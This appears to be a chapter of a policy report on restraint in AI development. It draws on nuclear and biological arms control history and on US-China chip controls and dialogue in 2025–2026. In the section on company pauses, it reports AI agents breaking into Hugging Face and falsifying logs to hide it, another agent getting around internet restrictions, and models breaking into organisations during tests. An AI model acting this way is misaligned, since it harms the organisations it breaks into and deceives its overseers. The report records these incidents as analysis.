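China has long refused to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal on the grounds that it is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Chinese officials want the two larger powers to reduce theirs first. It also cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. The United States could therefore have kept to the old limits for some time without falling behind either rival alone, but it was concerned about falling behind the two combined.

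That concern is hard to satisfy. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,550 and China has 600, the United States wants 2,150. Russia then wants 2,150 too, which raises the American target to 2,750, and so on. No pair of numbers satisfies both countries unless China has none. The two superpowers could ignore this problem while China had few weapons, but that became harder as China built more. Similarly, an AI agreement between the United States and China could last as long as every other developer remained far behind.

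Including China might not solve the problem either. Russian officials have asked for Britain and France to join any wider talks, because both are American allies with nuclear weapons. Egel and Vaynman warned in 2021 that in a three-way negotiation, terms that suited two of the countries might be unacceptable to the third. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

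China's absence may also have been an excuse for a government that wanted to build more weapons anyway. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames Trump for letting New START expire without trying to negotiate a replacement, though the association campaigns for such treaties. Russia had already suspended its participation. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* puts the cost of the planned American nuclear modernisation at $1.7 trillion.

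### Why nearly every state gave up the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) looks like a counterexample to this. Few weapons affect a state's relative position as much as nuclear weapons, yet about 190 states belong to the treaty, and all but five of them have promised not to acquire any.

One explanation is that the NPT does not require the leading powers to hold back. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, and requires little more of them than negotiating about disarmament in good faith. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and co-authors that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union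 rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would reduce the number of projects, but it would let the United States and China keep competing to develop frontier systems while everyone else abstained.

The number of members is also misleading. Kenya has no nuclear-armed enemy, so it gives up very little by promising not to build a bomb, and the treaty offers it help with civilian nuclear technology. Most members are in a similar position, since only about thirty states have ever seriously considered nuclear weapons. Egel and Vaynman conclude that broad treaties work best when most states give up little by complying and the danger could come from anywhere, while a narrower agreement works better against a threat from one or two known rivals.

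West Germany, Japan and South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though they faced nuclear-armed rivals, but the United States had promised to defend them. When South Korea began to doubt that promise in the early 1970s, it started a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it gave up under American pressure. A state with such a guarantee loses less of its relative military position by holding back. The United States could offer its allies similar protection in AI, but no stronger power exists to protect the United States or China.

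Argentina and Brazil, another pair of rivals, both had nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons, and they gave up that option together. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and both joined the NPT later in the decade. Their agreement was a small coalition inside a much larger treaty, and it probably mattered more to each of them than the promises of many distant states.

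Most of the states that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a rival that the treaty did not restrain. India had fought a war with China, which tested a bomb in 1964 and is allowed to keep its arsenal under the treaty. Pakistan long said it would join if India did. Israel, surrounded by hostile neighbours with larger populations, never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but Egel and Vaynman point out that its departure did not set off a rush for nuclear weapons. The countries it threatened most, South Korea and Japan, still had American protection.

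With so many explanations available, almost any list of members could be made to fit the theory, so the NPT supports it only weakly. Egypt and Ukraine do not fit it well. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 without an American guarantee, although most observers believed that its neighbour Israel already had the bomb. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. A state may hold back, whatever its rivals do, because it lacks the money to compete or wants good relations with a superpower.

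### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly as many members as the NPT and places the same obligations on the great powers as on everyone else, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

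Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention did little military harm to the other members. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal, which still deterred a biological attack. The Soviet programme put people, including Soviet citizens, at serious risk of accidents, but it never enabled Moscow to coerce anyone. The treaty could attract many members without inspections because most governments believed they would lose little if others cheated.

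This kind of treaty would be a poor model for AI if a lead brings a large advantage. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, whereas in Gan's main example a state has at most a year to respond to a secret AI project. The convention also shows that governments can sign a treaty that lacks the monitoring Coe and Vaynman think compliance requires. Their theory seems better at explaining which agreements hold than which ones governments sign.

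Even the discovery of the programme did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which finds that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence secrets. AI companies and armed forces could well object to inspections for similar reasons, even after one country had caught another cheating.

### Agreements between states that do not trust each other

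Vaynman's book argues that rivals are more likely to overcome these obstacles and reach agreements when political upheaval, such as a change of leader or mass protests, makes a state less sure what to expect from its adversary. This goes against the common view that arms control needs stability and trust.

Vaynman describes two ways this can happen. States that have been restraining themselves informally may start to doubt each other, and hedge by writing the arrangement down and exchanging some information. States that expect each other to cheat usually sign nothing, but if one of them begins to think its rival might have changed, it may risk an agreement, provided the inspections are strict.

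A numerical example shows how doubt can help. Suppose a state gains 4 from an agreement if its rival complies, loses 6 if the rival cheats, and gets 0 without an agreement. Strict inspection reduces the loss from cheating to 2, but the state loses 0.5 through the expense of inspection and the secrets it exposes.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Value without inspection | Value with strict inspection |
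|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5 | −1.9 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 2.9 |

A state that is 90% sure its rival will cheat refuses an agreement, whether it comes with strict inspection or none. If a new leader takes power in the rival state and the first state no longer knows what to expect, an agreement with strict inspection becomes worthwhile, but one without inspection still isn't.

The INF Treaty followed this pattern. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how much the Iran–Contra scandal and a lost midterm election had weakened Reagan. Neither side trusted the other, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably made the treaty possible.

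More agreements do not always mean more restraint, because states that hedge often write down limits they already observe. Upheaval can also bring a more hostile leader to power, as Japan's change of direction in the 1930s shows. For AI, the finding suggests that the United States and China need not wait for better relations to negotiate, but that any agreement would depend heavily on inspection.

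### Counting warheads and measuring AI

These lessons all come from a small number of cases. SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START involved the same two countries, and the naval treaties involved largely the same group of navies. States also seldom open negotiations that seem hopeless, so the record includes few of the hardest cases. If governments don't even begin talks when an important rival refuses to join, the treaties that were signed will make outsiders look like less of an obstacle than they are.

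AI also differs from the weapons that states have managed to limit. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objections to the comparison are that AI is useful throughout the economy, that private companies develop much of it, that it is digital and hard to detect, that experts disagree about its dangers, and that it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

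AI resembles interwar aircraft more than battleships, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. There is also no agreed unit of AI capability. Negotiators can count warheads, and the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore allow more capable models every year.

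The physical infrastructure of AI is more encouraging. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and few military secrets are kept there. Many American data centres fit that description, although they may also hold valuable models and be used for military work. Chinese data centres probably fit it less well, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to reveal more in countries whose governments keep more secrets.

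Coe and Vaynman also mention that the interwar powers could have agreed to ban all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, but did not. Spies could then easily have spotted cheating, because any new lorry factory would have broken the agreement. But the countries would also have lost the use of cars, tractors and lorries. A cap on every large training run, whatever its purpose, follows the same logic, though countries would give up much less because existing models would remain available.

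## What governments and companies did about restraint in 2025 and 2026

A government's complaints about other countries' AI are some evidence of its motives. If restraint were only a shared good, a government would object to any country doing too little. But if relative position also matters, it will object when particular rivals refuse to hold back, and may try to slow them while still developing AI itself.

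This test needs some care because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable systems, so even a government that cared only about accidents would complain mostly about one of those two countries. A better clue is whether a government's rules depend on what a developer does or on where it comes from. A government worried only about accidents would treat a reckless company at home much like a reckless one abroad. Rules are also better evidence than speeches, which are easy to make.

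### What the United States said, and what it restricted

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes AI development as a race for global dominance. It recommends less regulation, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. It also calls for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but does not propose slowing development.

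President Trump has kept to this position. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later, on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. Under it, the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks. In November, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management.

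These statements don't establish motive, because a government that thought the danger small would reject limits on AI whether or not it had a rival. Export controls are better evidence of motive, since they restrict some countries and not others.

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has changed the limit several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It let sales resume that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure, in return for 25% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times'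 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop this. The American law firm Katten describes the rule in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The amount is counted across linked data centres and includes computing that a middleman uses to train models for such a company. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence in any case, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to be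 diverted. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they report every month.

The limit is low, at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about two years to do the computation that outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unlinked data centres, which would help it serve customers but would be of little use for a single large training run.

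By the test, this is positional behaviour. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it requires a licence for careful and careless Chinese developers alike and does nothing about careless American ones. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The United States never enforced that rule, but it would have limited chip exports to most of the world, including many countries that don't threaten the American lead. The new rule's restricted list still includes countries such as Haiti and the Central African Republic, but only because it reuses an older list of arms embargoes. Katten says the rule is aimed mainly at China.

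The standard for which chips China may buy is also relative. In an interview reported in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Blackwell chips will be just as capable of training a dangerous model then, but American companies will have better ones.

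Relative position isn't the only motive. The US government allowed H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, which it would be unlikely to do if it cared only about position. Trump also delayed tougher chip limits. Before his trip to China, when reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he said he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. But part of the case for selling chips is about position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales in 2025 as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

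### What China proposed, and what it objected to

China has spoken much more favorably about international rules. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

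China also demands open access to technology in its proposals. Since 2023 it has objected to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI and to what it calls unilateral coercive measures, mainly American export controls. Common limits combined with open access would suit any country that was behind, because the limits would slow the leader at least as much as the follower and open access would help the follower catch up.

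China regulates AI services at home more closely than the United States does. Companies must submit public chatbots for a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on systems that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. These measures govern what a service may produce and how it treats its users. Because they do not limit the scale of training or the capability of models, China has not practised the kind of restraint discussed here either.

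The test therefore works less well for China than for the United States. The leading country's wish for safety conflicts with its wish to stay ahead, so its choices show which is stronger. A country that is behind has reason to favour a joint slowdown whether it wants safety or wants to catch up. Xi may well be sincere about human control, but a Chinese government that cared only about catching up could make the same speech. China could give better evidence by offering to let foreign inspectors count its chips, or by capping the size of its own companies' training runs.

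China complains that export controls hold it back. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the United States announced the November rule. China could carry out this threat because it dominates the supply of several minerals used in electronics. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire at the end of November. New controls on rare earths would be a bigger step and would probably end the trade truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thought Beijing would do better to work through the friendlier members of Trump's team.

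China is also trying to depend less on American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 because they were building up their own chip industry, which he thought was "many years behind". He had an interest in playing down what the controls might provoke. But if he is right about the orders, China is responding by developing its own supply, which is the response that makes an embargo risky for a coalition.

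### The US-China dialogue

The two governments nevertheless held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the Washington summit later that month, they made the dialogue a separate arrangement and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same and do not mention limits on development. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and China calls it the AI Dialogue.

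In September both sides agreed to establish the channel, but little had come of it two months later. By the Shenzhen meeting, they had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and its scope and operation were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the trip, Bessent had set out a somewhat larger agenda that also included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

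According to experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents would first require each government to make its own companies report serious ones. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

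Even under this modest arrangement, a government that reports an accident gives up some advantage, because it reveals to its rival what its systems can do and perhaps which defences failed. This is a small version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with weapons inspections. Triolo says the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. But a country that requires its companies to report incidents has part of the system it would need to show that it was keeping to a cap.

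Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives both countries a reason to avoid limits, since the United States wants to keep its lead and China still hopes to overtake it.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. The two governments had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

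If Bessent is right that the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI doesn't affect competition, it fits a theory of relative gains, which predicts that rivals can most easily agree on limits that leave neither of them behind. But the promise may affect competition more than he suggests. An armed force that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not, so the promise would be hard to keep in a fast-moving war. Both sides could make it easily because neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

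In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system known as the "dead hand", and they think automation would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, a growing American lead in AI would make the promise harder for China to keep.

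### Is there a race?

Rendall and colleagues also challenge the premise of American policy, arguing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that the United States could start the race it fears by talking and acting as if China were. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence, and Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took such statements seriously would have good reason to want a similar programme.

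A related criticism is that talk of a race benefits the people who promote it. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 statement in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would also help Meta, whose competitors include Chinese developers that give their models away. Companies can also cite competition with China in support of opposite conclusions. Nvidia, which wants to sell there, has long argued that export controls will strengthen Chinese chipmakers.

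The reply is that the claim may be true even if it is convenient. McGuire argues that a country as close behind as China could try to win later even if it is not racing now. American officials also say that Chinese models are already a threat. Bessent argued that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" models, which he said attackers were already using.

The evidence about chips is mixed. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every H200 it could get, but Chinese orders have been few, which supports Rendall and colleagues. However, Chinese companies have rented enough American chips abroad that the US government wrote a rule against it. The companies seem to want computing power badly, while the Chinese government seems to care more about not depending on the United States for it. That government may have longer-term aims than winning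 a race to superintelligence, though it could change its mind faster than it could build a chip industry.

Both sides of this argument can be partly right, since China may not be racing and Washington may still have no safe way to be sure of that. As in the two-state example with fearful governments, a modest chance that its rival is set on winning can keep each government from slowing down. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States improve safety on its own as well as through agreements, because some measures are worth taking whatever China intends.

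### Companies that paused on their own

Companies face a similar choice. Anthropic had promised to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough. It replaced that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The new condition openly reflects a concern for relative position. If every company adopted it, the followers would never pause, and the leader would pause only when it was well ahead. Companies that were roughly level would all continue, however dangerous their models had become. Anthropic's earlier promise did not have this flaw, but a company that kept it might have lost its place to a less careful competitor.

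Several companies nevertheless paused some of their AI work. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of a new model. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

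These decisions count against the claim that nobody shows restraint unless others do too. No treaty required them, and the companies' competitors had not agreed to do the same. The September pause is the stronger example, because OpenAI could not know how far it would fall behind.

The pauses are weaker evidence about what a state would do. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation, so much of the benefit of pausing goes to the company itself, whereas in the ten-state example most of the benefit of restraint goes to others. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, about 8% of a six-month lead, so the United States lost little ground to China, although OpenAI may have lost more to its American competitors. The pauses suggest that developers will stop for a while when their own systems have visibly gone wrong. It would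 be much harder for a government to get restraint that starts before an accident and lasts for years.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Trump said that the country needed only a smart president to keep AI under control.

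The companies promised unconditionally to let in evaluators, the step that least weakens their competitive position. Evaluators may find problems, but a company that admits them can keep training at full speed. Amodei treated slowing down as dependent on the rest of the industry and other governments.

Gan gives a reason for caution about making such slowdowns compulsory in one country. In a model where the follower keeps racing, capping the risk that a leading country's developers may take each month lowers the chance that they cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The cap has its greatest effect late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and the delay then lets the follower catch up. This finding depends on the model's assumptions about how risk grows, but it suggests that a national rule should spread any delay over a longer period and that its designers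 should check its effect on risk from abroad as well as at home.

### Who would have to join

The main proposals for restraint differ in whose participation they require. The AI Futures Project's Plan A requires the United States and China. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited centres.

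Two members may be enough to start such a pause but not to finish it. Scher and colleagues estimated that the next closest developer would need only a couple of years to catch up. If that is right, a five-year pause would need some way to restrain third countries before it was half over, unless those countries had fallen further behind by 2035. The rising cost of monitoring in Gan's model is a second difficulty.

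The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, deals with third countries from the start. The institute is an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. The United States and China would also lead this agreement, but it is meant to have many more members, partly because its halt could last for decades.

Neither proposal can begin without the United States and China, which have so far agreed only to talk. Other writers have therefore suggested that middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, should form a coalition first. Its influence would come mainly from supplying things that the United States and China need, since countries with no frontier developers remove very little danger by promising not to build superintelligence. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced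 chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory.

In the earlier example with two rival states, racing was better than restraint by d − 1.5, whatever the other state did. If middle powers could withhold goods worth more than that from any superpower that raced, both superpowers would do better to hold back, even without an agreement between them. The goods would need to be worth more than 0.5 when d is 2, and more than 3.5 when d is 5. Middle powers might therefore succeed if a lead in AI is moderately valuable, but probably not if governments think it decisive.

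They would also have to put the same pressure on both superpowers. If they acted only against China, they would help the United States win. Acting against the United States would be very difficult for countries that rely on it for defence, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off their access to its models and chips.

So far, several of these countries have moved in the other direction. On 15 November, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and AI supply chains. For now, the partners are using what leverage they have over chip supply to support one of the two rivals, the United States.
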